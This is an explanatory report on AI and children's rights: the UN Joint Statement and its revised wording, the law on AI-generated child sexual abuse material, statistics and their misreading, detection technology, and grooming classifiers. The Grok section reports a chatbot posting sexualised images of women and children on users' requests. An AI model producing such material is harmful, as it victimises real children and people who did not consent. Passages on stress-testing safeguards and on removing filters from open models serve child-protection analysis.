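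The Slovak plan is easier to check than the Joint Statement because it names institutions and dates. But Štefánek is describing his own government's work, and he calls Slovakia a "proactive leader". He lists the tasks without saying whether anyone completed them.

He does not mention the Geneva text. The published Joint Statement does not name Slovakia, and no report of a Slovak signature has turned up from a ministry, the country's mission in Geneva or its news agency, TASR. The Joint Statement identifies its contributors only by their logos, so a Slovak institution could be among them, but that would not make the Slovak state a signatory.

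At a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026, six UN bodies launched a coalition that states could join. UN News (2026) listed seventeen countries that had joined by then, including Slovakia's neighbours Austria and the Czech Republic, but not Slovakia itself.

A Slovak signature would have changed little in law, because Slovakia is already a party to the Convention and has to report to the Committee on how it treats children. It last did so in January 2025, when a state secretary from the labour ministry led the delegation that presented the country's sixth report (UN Geneva, 2025). The Committee can ask Slovakia about AI at its next review whether or not a Slovak representative attended on 19 January.

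### Two versions with one date

ITU has published two different English versions of the Joint Statement, both marked November 2025. The version on its website in January 2026 used stronger language than the one there in June. The Spanish translation, ITU's *Declaración conjunta sobre inteligencia artificial y derechos del niño* (2025), follows the earlier version and was still online in February.

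The first four rows of the table give the English wording of both versions. In the last two rows, the earlier wording is translated from the Spanish.

| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| The opening appeal | The signers "urge" states, companies and others to act | They "encourage" them to act |
| Audits and child rights impact assessments (3e) | Companies "shall conduct" them | Companies "should conduct" them |
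| Privacy and safety by design (4d) | AI systems "must embed" them | AI systems "should embed" them |
| Age assurance (4c) | States "can consider" requiring it | States "should consider" requiring it |
| Sexual abuse committed with AI (4b) | States explicitly criminalise it | States "should explicitly criminalize" it |
| Violence against children through AI (4a) | All forms of it must be prevented and addressed | "Every effort should be made" to prevent and address it |

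Most of the changes weakened the text. The last one is substantive, because a government can make every effort and still fail. The wording on age assurance became stronger. The earlier version only allowed states to consider requiring it, and the later one recommends that they do.

The versions also differ in smaller ways. The later English version has an extra endnote on legal liability, which cites the International Labour Organization's 1999 convention on the worst forms of child labour. It also describes the child's best interests as "a primary consideration", a phrase from the Convention that has no equivalent in the Spanish. The Spanish tells states to resolve conflicts between children's rights case by case, which the later English omits.

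The later version was online by 19 June 2026. A copy with the older layout was still available at a different address on 22 May, so ITU may have made the change that spring, or both versions may have been online for longer. ITU does not appear to have explained the change, and the later version has no revision date or list of corrections.

It isn't certain which version the co-signatories signed, since ITU's record of the copy submitted on 19 January doesn't include the wording. The stronger version is more likely, because it was online that month and 5Rights wrote in its article on the launch that AI systems likely to affect children "must embed" privacy and safety by design. If so, thirteen bodies are now listed on a text that differs from the one they signed, and it is unclear whether all of them approved the changes.

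Neither version is binding, so the revision did not remove anyone's legal duties, but it does matter to people who quote the document. If a campaigner tells a company that it "shall" carry out impact assessments, the company can reply that the current text uses "should", and each can produce an official ITU copy with their wording.

### Where the binding duties come from

The Joint Statement is guidance, as CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, says in *UN bodies issue joint statement on AI and children's rights*. A treaty binds a state because the state has agreed to it, usually by ratifying it. The co-signatories cannot agree on a government's behalf, however strongly they word the statement.

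5Rights went further in January. It wrote that the Joint Statement "mandates" safe design and makes clear that AI systems "must never interact with or impact children" unless they have been rigorously tested or designed to respect children's rights. Neither the Spanish translation nor the later English version contains such a ban. The open letter that 5Rights and other groups published for the UN meeting in July was more carefully worded. It traced states' obligations to international law and named the Joint Statement as one of several texts that "all point in the same direction".

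Some of the recommendations nevertheless repeat what the Convention already requires. The first is the clearest example. Article 4 of the Convention obliges states to take all "appropriate legislative, administrative, and other measures" to put children's rights into practice. The Joint Statement uses almost the same phrase, with "necessary" in place of "appropriate", but the signers only *encourage* states to take these measures. The measures are still mandatory for parties to the Convention, though this wording could make them seem optional.

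The same is true of considering children's best interests (6a), hearing their views (8a) and protecting them from violence (4a), which correspond to articles 3, 12 and 19. Other recommendations have no such clear basis. For instance, no article of the Convention mentions emotional attachment to a machine or lessons in how AI works. A government could argue that its general duties to protect and educate children leave it free to decide whether to act on those points.

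No international court enforces the Convention. The Committee questions each government every few years and publishes its conclusions. These are not legally binding, but a government that ignores them will probably face the same questions at its next review. Kiladze said in Tbilisi that the Committee had already begun to raise AI in these reviews and to include recommendations on it in its conclusions. The reviews are probably the most promising way for the Joint Statement to influence governments, because the Committee conducts them and also co-wrote the statement.

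The Joint Statement also draws on a newer treaty, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Four endnotes cite it to support the recommendations on risk assessment, transparency, accountability and remedies. States outside Europe can join, and the treaty binds only those that ratify it. The Council of Europe has a Slovak translation, *Rámcový dohovor Rady Európy o umelej inteligencii a ľudských právach*, but this does not make Slovakia a party.

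Even for its parties, the AI convention supports only part of the Joint Statement. It covers public authorities fully, but each party can choose whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or deal with the risks by other means. National defence is outside its scope, so it adds nothing to the recommendations on weapons. The Joint Statement cites the convention's articles 8, 9 and 16 but not article 18, which requires parties to take account of children's particular needs and vulnerabilities.

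### Companies

A company cannot join the Convention, so for companies the signers rely on the UN Guiding Principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The Principles have three parts: states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims need access to a remedy. The word "responsibility" is deliberate, because society expects companies to respect human rights even where national law is weak, but nobody can sue a company simply for breaching the Principles.

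The Joint Statement borrows closely from the Principles. The sentence saying that states should "set out clearly the expectation" that companies based in their territory respect children's rights repeats the second Principle, with "children's rights" in place of "human rights". The sentence before it, on protecting children from violations by companies, follows the first Principle. But the first Principle says that states *must* protect people from such abuse, while the later version of the Joint Statement says that they *should*. On this point the revised text is weaker than the Principles, which are fifteen years old and also not binding.

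A company becomes legally bound when a government turns the expectation into law. France did this in 2017, when it required its largest companies to plan for and prevent serious human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains. A country could do the same for child rights impact assessments. Until it does, an AI developer there can legally ignore that recommendation, though data protection, product safety and criminal law still apply.

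### From a recommendation to a criminal law

Point 4b, on making AI-generated child sexual abuse material a crime, shows how the layers fit together. It has no endnote, so readers have to find the binding source themselves.

Article 34 of the Convention commits states to protect children from all forms of sexual exploitation, including their exploitative use in pornographic material, but it doesn't specify which acts should be crimes. The Optional Protocol adds a more specific duty to criminalise, which extends to altered photographs of real children. A man who uses an image generator to make a photograph of his neighbour's daughter appear nude, and sends the result to a friend, has broken his country's criminal code if the legislature has done what the Protocol requires. Neither the Protocol nor the Joint Statement applies to him directly.

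For this case, the recommendation adds almost nothing to what parties to the Protocol, including the United States, are already obliged to do. In other cases it goes further. The signers want states to criminalise the abuse *explicitly*, while under the Protocol a general offence that never mentions AI is enough, as long as it covers the act. The Protocol also covers possession only when the owner means to pass the material on, so a country that allowed people to keep AI-generated abuse images of real children for private use could still meet its minimum. That country would hardly meet 4b, in which the signers ask for all forms of online abuse committed with AI to be punished.

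The wording on grooming has a different source, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 and which the endnotes mention. The signers' phrase, "solicitation or grooming for the purpose of committing a sexual offence against a child", matches the title of the convention's article 15. That article requires parties to make grooming a crime, filling the gap the Protocol left. But the convention needs forty ratifications before it takes effect, and even then it will bind only the states that have joined.

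## How much sexual material involving children is made with AI, and what can stop it?

Point 4b asks governments to act against AI-generated abuse material, but nobody knows how much of it exists, because much of it never leaves its makers' computers. The available counts suggest that the problem is growing, though it is much smaller than the most quoted American figure implies. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds abuse material online and works to remove it. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that in 2025 IWF analysts confirmed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse.

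### Whom the images harm

The most familiar form is an altered photograph of a real child. "Nudify" apps turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude, and many of the people who use them on children are children themselves. IWF writes that in a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and 11 boys had helped to make or spread the images. In 2024, thousands of sexual deepfakes circulated on Telegram in South Korea, in a scandal that involved more than 200 schools and universities as well as the army. Teenagers made up more than 80 per cent of those arrested. South Korea then made it a crime to possess or view such deepfakes.

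A girl in one of those classes has to sit next to people who have seen the picture, and it is little comfort that the body in it isn't hers. She can't know who has kept a copy. Someone may also use it to extort money or real images from her.

Adults do this too. American technology companies must report suspected abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for these reports. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page counts more than 275 identified children who were direct victims of AI-generated abuse material in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them.

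Offenders also make new images of children whose abuse was photographed years ago. The IWF describes a woman it calls Olivia, now in her twenties, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. Offenders have trained models on those pictures to produce more. Another survivor, Megan, told the Guardian that altered images could give the false impression that she had enjoyed the abuse.

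In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, cited by IWF, nearly 70 per cent of survivors constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen images of their abuse, and 30 per cent had already been recognised this way. The survey predates AI image generators, so it doesn't measure how much they add to that fear, but a model that keeps producing new pictures of the same person is unlikely to reduce it.

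### If the child does not exist

The remaining form is the wholly synthetic image, which shows no identifiable child. Some people argue that such an image has no victim and might even protect children, by giving people with a sexual interest in them a substitute for real abuse material. The first claim has serious legal support. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on "virtual" child pornography, partly on the ground that producing it does not involve abusing a child.

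One reply is that real children are involved, because the models learned from photographs of them, sometimes including photographs of abuse. When Amazon checked the public web images it had collected for training its models, it confirmed 4,376 as abuse material. A developer that collected similar data without checking it probably trained on such material too. This reply is weaker for a model whose developer cleaned the data well.

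Another reply concerns the effect on viewers. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) argue that synthetic material may make it easier to start offending, accustom users to more extreme content, and weaken whatever holds back people with a sexual interest in children. They warn against treating it as a way to reduce harm, and IWF adds that there is no evidence that it does so.

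The evidence for the opposite effect is not very strong either. IWF cites a 2021 survey by the Finnish group Protect Children of people who used abuse material on the dark web. Of 5,171 respondents, 44 per cent said that viewing it had made them think about seeking contact with children, and 37 per cent said they had sought contact afterwards. But the respondents chose to take part, and people who already intended to approach children may also view the most material. The survey also predates today's image generators. It gives good reason to doubt that synthetic images are a safe substitute, but it does not prove that they cause abuse.

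The most convincing reply is that realistic synthetic images can divert police from helping real children. IWF's analysts can sometimes tell that an image is synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the scene never happened. Detectives who don't recognise the child may spend days looking for someone who doesn't exist. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) makes the same point about images with no identifiable victim. This is enough to justify banning realistic synthetic images, whatever their effect on viewers. It doesn't apply to obvious cartoons, so a ban on those needs a different justification.

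### The "67,000 cases"

Lennon's UN News article on the Joint Statement reports that "technology-facilitated child abuse cases" in the United States rose from 4,700 in 2023 to more than 67,000 in 2024. He attributes the figures to Childlight, a research institute at the University of Edinburgh. Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) repeated the figures in February and also described them as cases.

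The two numbers count reports, not cases. Claridge (2025), in *Artificial intelligence fuels major rise in child sexual abuse images*, covered the same Childlight research and described them as reports logged by NCMEC. NCMEC publishes the same totals for reports with some link to generative AI that were made to its CyberTipline, which companies and the public use to report suspected exploitation.

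A report only means that someone suspected abuse. Several reports can concern the same picture, and some turn out to involve no abuse. "Technology-facilitated" is also far too broad a label for the AI-related reports. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). "In the US" is doubtful too, because American companies have users all over the world. Childlight's *Into the Light Index 2025* (2025), for example, relies mainly on NCMEC's reports for its figures on India, Bangladesh and Pakistan.

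The link to generative AI can also be very loose. NCMEC's form has a single "Generative AI" checkbox. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn explains that companies tick it for very different reasons. A user may have generated an abuse image, typed a request for one, or uploaded an old photograph of real abuse to a chatbot. A company may also have found abuse material in the data it was collecting to train a model, in which case AI did not make anything.

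This last use may already have inflated the 2024 figure. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year, according to Pfefferkorn. If it ticked the box on all of them, as it seems to have done the following year, those reports make up almost half of the 67,000.

### What the 1.5 million reports contained

NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, 22 times as many as the year before. Its breakdown shows that few of them clearly concern new AI-generated images.

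| What was reported | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Possible abuse material in Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| A user put an abuse file into an AI tool, or altered one, without a text prompt | more than 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | more than 133,000 |
| A user uploaded a file and typed a prompt to try to generate abuse material | more than 30,000 |
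| Abuse material in other companies' training data | more than 12,000 |
| A user generated or possessed AI-generated abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |

The rows add up to roughly 1.43 million, and NCMEC doesn't explain the difference. Only about 7,000 reports, less than 0.5% of the total, definitely concern someone who made or had AI-generated abuse material.

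Amazon scanned billions of public images and videos before training its models and automatically reported 1,098,047 possible matches. Human reviewers later found that 99.6 per cent of these were false positives. Amazon says it has retracted the false positives and kept the 4,376 real reports. Without the retracted reports, NCMEC's total for 2025 falls to about 400,000.

In July 2025 the New York Times described a flood of AI-generated images and reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. Pfefferkorn points out that 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon, and that none of Amazon's reports involved AI-generated material. This took a long time to come out, and in the meantime a press release for a US Senate bill cited the Times article. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) quotes the head of the CyberTipline,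 Fallon McNulty, who said that Amazon's reports contained "very little to almost no information". Pfefferkorn blames both organizations, because Amazon could have explained its reports in a few sentences and NCMEC could have designed a better form. NCMEC told her that it is rebuilding its reporting system over several years.

AI-related reports from other companies and the public still rose, from about 105,000 in the first half of 2025 to around 300,000 in the second half, if NCMEC's total is right. Some of this growth may come from companies that started looking harder, which would be good news. Ranking AI companies by their number of reports would therefore tend to penalize the careful ones.

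NCMEC's most useful figure, though less well known, counts files that a person judged to be AI-made. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent the files had labelled only about 11,000. The staff count may include copies, and staff will have missed some AI-made files. For comparison, NCMEC received 61.8 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone.

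### What IWF confirmed

IWF's count is smaller and stricter because an analyst checks whether each item meets the legal definition of abuse material. Of the 8,029 items in 2025, 4,586 were images, or 1 per cent of all the abuse images the charity confirmed that year, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The other 3,443 were videos, about 5 per cent of the 63,682 videos in IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*.

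There had been only 13 AI videos in 2024. The IWF calls this an increase of 26,385 per cent, which is correct but not very informative because the starting number is so small. The content of the videos is more worrying, as analysts put 65 per cent of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other abuse videos. Girls appeared in 97 per cent of the AI images.

The number of AI images fell in 2025. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* page gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025 together, which implies about 7,000 images in 2024 and a third fewer the next year. In the first six months of 2026, IWF assessed 6,310 AI images as illegal, 40 per cent more than in all of 2025, according to the bdnews24 article *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images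 Surge 40%, 2026 Half-Year Figures Top Entire* (Pandey, 2026) shows that this comparison uses a 2025 total of 4,512. IWF's own annual data gives 4,586, which makes the rise 38 per cent.

Such swings are not surprising, because the 2025 items came from only 491 reports and a few large collections can change the annual total a lot. The count is best read as a minimum, since IWF can't see what people keep offline or send through encrypted networks, and its analysts now find AI images that are grainy and badly lit, like real photographs. The rise since 2024 is probably real, but half a year of data is too little to show how fast it is.

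### What children report

UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL asked children directly, so their estimate does not depend on finding hidden images. In each of 11 countries, interviewers surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 and about 1,000 parents or carers. The researchers then scaled up the national results using population figures and estimates of how many children are online. UNICEF reports that at least 1.2 million children in those countries said someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year.

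In some of the countries the rate was 1 in 25. That would be about 40 children in a sample of 1,000, so even with perfect sampling the true rate could be from about 3 to 5 per cent. Global Issues wrongly writes as if 1 in 25 applied to all the countries, and the Greek newspaper To Vima wrongly presents the 1.2 million as a worldwide figure. The worldwide number must be higher, since most of the world's children live outside these countries, but the survey can't show by how much.

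Some children don't know that a fake of them exists, and others won't tell an interviewer. But a child may also count a crude edit made without AI, or a picture they have only heard about. This is still the best evidence of how many children are affected. It suggests that most victims never appear in the other statistics, perhaps because the pictures circulate in private chats among people who know each other.

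British children are also reporting more fakes. They can use a service called Report Remove to ask IWF and the helpline Childline to get sexual images of them taken off the internet. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* records 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed the image was fake or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Not all of these images involved AI, and some of the growth may be because more children know about the service.

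### Grok

Such images spread quickly on the social network X in the weeks around the launch of the Joint Statement. From late December 2025, users asked X's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Many of the pictures showed women who had not consented, and some showed children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted, sorted them with the help of AI, and scaled up the result. The estimate of 23,000 is based on only about a hundred images of children in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by about 20 per cent in either direction. The definition of "sexualised" matters more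 than this sampling error, because it included people in swimwear or underwear, and many such pictures would not count as child sexual abuse material in court. The 23,000 is not comparable with IWF's 4,586, because IWF's analysts applied a legal test to each picture.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January, a week after the launch in Geneva. X first limited image generation to paying users and then restricted the editing of photographs of real people, as The Independent reported in *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos*. A company could have tested for this problem before release with a few obvious requests. In its statement of 4 February, UNICEF doesn't name Grok but warns that the risks grow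 when a company builds an image generator into a social network.

### How platforms recognise abuse images

The oldest technical defence is hash matching. When an analyst confirms that a picture shows abuse, software calculates a hash, a short code that identifies the picture, and adds it to a list. Platforms check the hash of each new upload against this list, so they don't need to hold the abuse images.

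With an ordinary hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which describe the rough pattern of a picture and stay almost the same when someone resizes it. If the code is 64 ones and zeros, a resized copy might differ from the original in three places, and an unrelated picture in about thirty. The platform sets a cut-off between these numbers and treats any picture with fewer differences as a match.

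Amazon made a million false reports because its cut-off for matches was too generous. The company told journalists that it had chosen an "over-inclusive threshold" on purpose. That makes sense for cleaning training data, because wrongly discarding a million harmless pictures out of billions does little harm, but it makes no sense for reporting people to the authorities, since there was only one real image in about 250 reports. Amazon should have used the generous cut-off to delete images and had people check the matches before reporting them. Human reviewers already check each match in its photo storage service.

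Hash matching can only find pictures that someone has already confirmed as abuse material. An image generator makes a new picture every time, so hash matching will miss a fake of a classmate when it is first shared. It can still help stop copies, because the IWF adds realistic AI images to its hash list after confirming them, and platforms that use the list can then block them.

To find new images, platforms need a classifier trained on many examples of abuse. These classifiers are hard to build because almost nobody is legally allowed to keep such examples. IWF has legal permission to keep them and has helped companies develop and train their safety tools. A classifier also has to determine whether the person in the picture is under 18, which even people often get wrong with teenagers. It will also raise many false alarms, so someone has to check the flagged pictures before anyone calls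 the police.

### Stopping a model from making them

It is better if the model can't produce the image in the first place. A developer can start by matching the training data against hash lists of known abuse images and running a classifier over the rest. This keeps the model from learning from known abuse, but it isn't sufficient because, as IWF explains, a model that has learned separately what children and sexual activity look like can combine the two. Leaving out sexual images of adults as well would reduce this risk, but it would also make the model less useful for some legal purposes.

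A company that runs its model on its own servers can also refuse requests for sexual images of children, refuse to edit certain uploaded photographs, and run a classifier on each finished picture before the user sees it. It can close accounts and report users to NCMEC. Checks like these presumably led to most of the 30,000 reports of attempted generation in 2025.

Labels can help police distinguish generated images from photographs of children who need rescuing. Amazon's image models, for example, put an invisible watermark in each picture and attach a record of where it came from. These labels don't help the girl shown in a generated picture, and an image without a watermark may still be synthetic, because not every generator adds one.

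### Removing images after they spread

When prevention fails, victims need the images removed quickly. NCMEC's Take It Down service lets people anonymously ask participating platforms to remove sexual images of them, real or AI-generated. The US Take It Down Act has required platforms since May 2026 to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

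Two days is much faster than many victims could expect before, but a picture can spread through a school in an hour. UNICEF wants companies to prevent the images from circulating, and to remove any that get through immediately instead of days after a victim complains. Companies are far from doing this, and Childlight found that abuse material is taking longer to remove after it is first seen. It attributes the delay partly to the growing volume and partly to platforms' decisions, such as encrypting messages by default.

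### Testing a model without committing a crime

A company can't know whether its safeguards work unless someone tries to get past them. If a tester gets past the safeguards against child sexual abuse material, the model produces that material. Making it is a serious crime in many countries, whatever the reason, so the police may investigate the tester. The Joint Statement, as published by ITU, recommends adversarial testing (3e) and repeated stress-testing (4g) but doesn't mention this obstacle.

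Companies can legally do some testing. They can check whether the model refuses a request, stopping the test before it generates an image, or check whether it makes any sexual images of adults. Neither test shows for certain what would happen if the safeguards failed.

The UK government's answer is to let designated bodies, possibly including IWF, test models for this purpose without breaking the law. This is sensible, and other countries should copy it. However, IWF points out that no law obliges a company to test its model before release or to share the results. A careless developer can therefore avoid testing by not inviting the testers. The government could fix this by requiring tests for every image or video generator on the British market.

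### Why openly released models are harder to control

These safeguards largely depend on a company running the model and monitoring how people use it. Some developers instead publish the model itself, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. This benefits researchers and small firms and is better for privacy. But the developer can no longer see requests, block accounts or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Users can also remove the filters or train the model further on their own material.

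IWF says offenders who make abuse material prefer open models. UNICEF USA adds that these models now run on ordinary consumer hardware. IWF cites an estimate that open models are several months behind the best commercial ones and warns that the gap is narrowing, so within a year or so home computers will probably be able to produce any kind of image that a commercial model can produce today.

NCMEC's reports come mostly from companies, and no company monitors the models people run at home. We therefore learn a lot from the reports about people who use commercial chatbots, but very little about the offenders whom IWF considers most serious.

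Developers have the best chance to make an open model safe before its release, when they can still clean the training data and test the result. Afterwards, websites can refuse to host versions that someone has adapted for abuse, and governments can make it a crime to create or share them, but neither measure will reach every copy. Point 4g doesn't help much here because it uses the words "accessible and adaptable" to describe models that address child safety, and offenders exploit adaptability.

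Nudify apps should be easier to stop, even though some probably use open models. A commercial app needs customers, so it needs advertising, a way to take payments and usually a place in an app store or search engine. Governments can put pressure on the companies that provide these services. A fourteen-year-old who can't find an app in a few minutes usually won't learn to run a model at home instead.

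### The law in late 2026

The UK comes closest to having the explicit criminal law set out in recommendation 4b. Abuse images are illegal there whether they are photographs, realistic fakes or obvious drawings. By October 2026 it had also become a crime to adapt or distribute AI models designed to make such images, bdnews24 reports. The government also plans to ban nudify tools and act against guides that teach offenders how to use AI. These measures go beyond 4b, which doesn't mention the tools.

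In the United States, according to IWF's summary from March 2026, prosecutors can use the ordinary child abuse material laws if an image shows a real child, but need the obscenity laws if AI invented the child entirely. A federal district court has held that the Constitution may protect someone who only possesses such material privately, though not someone who produces it. No federal law specifically banned models built to generate it. US law therefore covers the worst cases but falls short of 4b, and the Constitution may prevent Congress from closing the gap completely.

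Some EU member states still do not criminalise AI-generated abuse images, according to IWF. A revised directive would require all of them to do so, and a proposed provision would also require them to criminalise the models that offenders adapt to make such images. Lawmakers were still negotiating when IWF published *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse in* in March 2026, and in October IWF was again urging the EU to act. The EU's AI Act sets general safety rules for AI systems, but IWF sees no guarantee that regulators will prioritise abuse material under it.

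The Philippines adopted a broader definition in 2022, before most people had heard of image generators. Under Republic Act 11930, its law against online sexual abuse of children, a computer-generated image of a person who appears to be a child counts as a child, so prosecutors don't have to prove that a real child was involved. The law can cover material made with generative AI without mentioning the technology, although 4b calls for something more explicit.

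Besides a good definition, 4b asks for investigation and punishment. Childlight reports that police in some countries lack the data access, training or money to act on the reports they receive. It offers help with this to India, Pakistan and other countries. Giving police time to look at the reports might do more for children in India and Pakistan than another amendment to the criminal code. It would also help if companies stopped sending empty reports.

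## How does AI change grooming, and can it be detected without reading everyone's messages?

AI has probably made grooming easier, and fake images have given offenders a new way to extort children, but nobody knows how often either happens. Platforms can find some groomers without reading messages, by using children's reports and looking at how accounts behave. Searching everyone's private messages might find more, but with today's classifiers it would also expose many innocent conversations to strangers. The EU has been arguing about this trade-off since 2022.

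### The evidence that offenders use AI

In his UN News article on the Joint Statement, Lennon reports that offenders can use AI to analyse a child's online behaviour, emotional state and interests, and tailor their approach. He attributes this to "organisations that advocate for children" without naming any, and he cites no prosecution, police assessment or survey of victims. The claim is plausible, since advertisers already use software to infer people's moods and interests from what they post. But it is second-hand expert opinion about what offenders could do. It doesn't show how many do it, or whether it works better than the flattery, gifts and pressure that groomers used before chatbots.

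Reports of grooming have risen steeply. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives figures from NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports, which received 7,691 grooming reports concerning the EU in 2022, 32,303 in 2023 and 106,069 in 2024. These figures can't show whether AI caused the rise, because they don't record whether offenders used it. Companies may also have looked harder for grooming, and since May 2024 US law has required them to report the enticement of children, which was previously optional.

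NCMEC put only about 3,000 of its AI-linked reports for 2025 in the category that includes exploitation through chat. That number could easily be too low, because a message an offender wrote with a chatbot's help looks like any other.

The evidence on sexual extortion is somewhat stronger. Lennon writes that explicit fakes of real children are "driving a new form of sexual extortion". In June 2023 the FBI warned that offenders were turning ordinary photographs into explicit fakes to harass or extort people, and that children were among the victims who had come forward. UNICEF's 11-country survey suggests that sexual deepfakes of children are common, but it did not measure how often they are used for extortion, so the number of children extorted this way remains unknown.

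These fakes undermine the usual advice to teenagers never to send anyone a nude picture. A girl who follows it can still receive a threat to share a fake nude made from her school photograph. She knows the picture is fake, but she may pay anyway because she can't be sure her classmates will believe her.

### How platforms look for grooming

Hash matching, which finds copies of known images, is little help in detecting grooming because every conversation is new. Platforms have to look for suspicious patterns instead.

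The company can detect some of these patterns without reading messages, using traffic data such as who writes to whom and when. If an adult writes to dozens of children they have no connection with, and most of the children ignore or block them, a moderator should probably take a look. But this method may also flag harmless adults, such as a new football coach who writes to dozens of children in his first week.

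A text classifier examines the messages themselves. In a typical design, a language model turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Engineers then use conversations that people have labelled to train a second program to give high scores to conversations that resemble grooming.

The EU currently allows companies to scan messages for grooming under the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). In its preamble, the lawmakers write that suspicion of grooming should rest on objective risk factors, such as a difference in age and the likely involvement of a child. They add that the technology should look only for suspicious patterns and should not be able to deduce the substance of what people write. It is hard to see how a program could recognise grooming without deducing something about the substance. Perhaps the lawmakers would accept a program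 that produces only a score.

Human moderators read what the software flags and decide whether to suspend the account and report it. They also handle reports from children. These reports are better for privacy because one of the people in the conversation has chosen to share it. But grooming works by winning a child's trust, so many children won't report it until late, if at all.

### How accurate is the software?

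The most useful recent figures on detecting grooming come from Yubo, a social app on which teenagers meet new people. Of the five companies that sent the European Commission data on their voluntary searches in 2023 and 2024, only Yubo reported looking for grooming. Its moderators acted on 80 per cent of the cases that the software flagged as grooming in 2023, and on 87 per cent in 2024.

That is impressive, but it doesn't show how many groomers the software missed. The moderators may also have made mistakes in either direction, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked their decisions. Grooming is probably more common on an app for meeting strangers than in family messaging, so it's easier to get a high share of flags right there. The same software might do much worse on a general messaging service.

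Academic research gives reasons to be cautious about automated detection. Most earlier work sorted whole chats into grooming and not grooming, but *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025) tested whether classifiers could distinguish degrees of risk. It followed up a finding that models scored high-risk conversations much too low because offenders in those conversations used indirect and coded language. The new tests showed that the amount of coded language differs between groups of participants, so the same model works better for some groups than for others.

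Training data is another problem. Researchers rarely have access to real victims' conversations, so most use chats between offenders and decoys, adults who pose as children to catch them. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) warns that models trained on these chats may generalise badly. A decoy, unlike a real child, is trying to get the offender to incriminate himself, so the two kinds of conversation are likely to go differently. High accuracy on decoy chats is therefore a poor guide to how a classifier will perform on a real platform. If offenders start writing with AI, their messages may resemble the old training chats even less.

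### One billion messages

Because grooming is rare, most of the messages that even a very accurate classifier flags can be innocent. Suppose 1,000 of a billion messages are grooming, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It would find 990 grooming messages but also raise about a million false alarms, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right. If moderators spent one minute on each flag, they would need almost 17,000 hours, nearly all of it spent reading innocent people's messages.

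The rate of one message in a million is hypothetical but not unreasonable. Microsoft told the European Commission that 0.00027 per cent of the items it scanned worldwide, or roughly three in a million, were child sexual abuse material.

The result improves if the platform classifies whole conversations. Suppose the billion messages make up ten million conversations of 100 messages each, and the 1,000 grooming messages all come from 50 of them, 20 in each. A classifier with the same error rates, applied once to each conversation, raises only 10,000 false alarms.

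Alternatively, the platform could keep the original classifier but flag a conversation only when it contains at least three suspicious messages. Almost every grooming conversation will reach that threshold. If the errors are independent, an innocent conversation has about a 0.015 per cent chance of reaching it, which gives roughly 1,500 false alarms.

The platform can also use what it knows about the accounts. Suppose only 200,000 of the conversations are between an adult and a child with no known connection, and these include 45 of the 50 grooming conversations. Checking only those 200,000 leaves about 30 false alarms.

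| What the platform checks | Grooming found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message separately | 990 of 1,000 messages | About 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Every conversation as a whole | 49 or 50 of 50 conversations | About 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Every conversation, with a flag after three suspicious messages | 50 of 50 conversations | About 1,500 | 1 in 30 |
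| The same, but only between adults and children with no known connection | 45 of 50 conversations | About 30 | 3 in 5 |

The last two rows are too optimistic, because a classifier's errors are not independent. Two teenagers flirting with each other will set it off repeatedly. The last row also requires the platform to know which users are children, and it misses offenders who lie about their age or already know the child. Still, the differences between rows are large enough that the choice of what to score can matter more than a slightly better classifier. This may also explain part of Yubo's success, since it counts cases rather than single messages.

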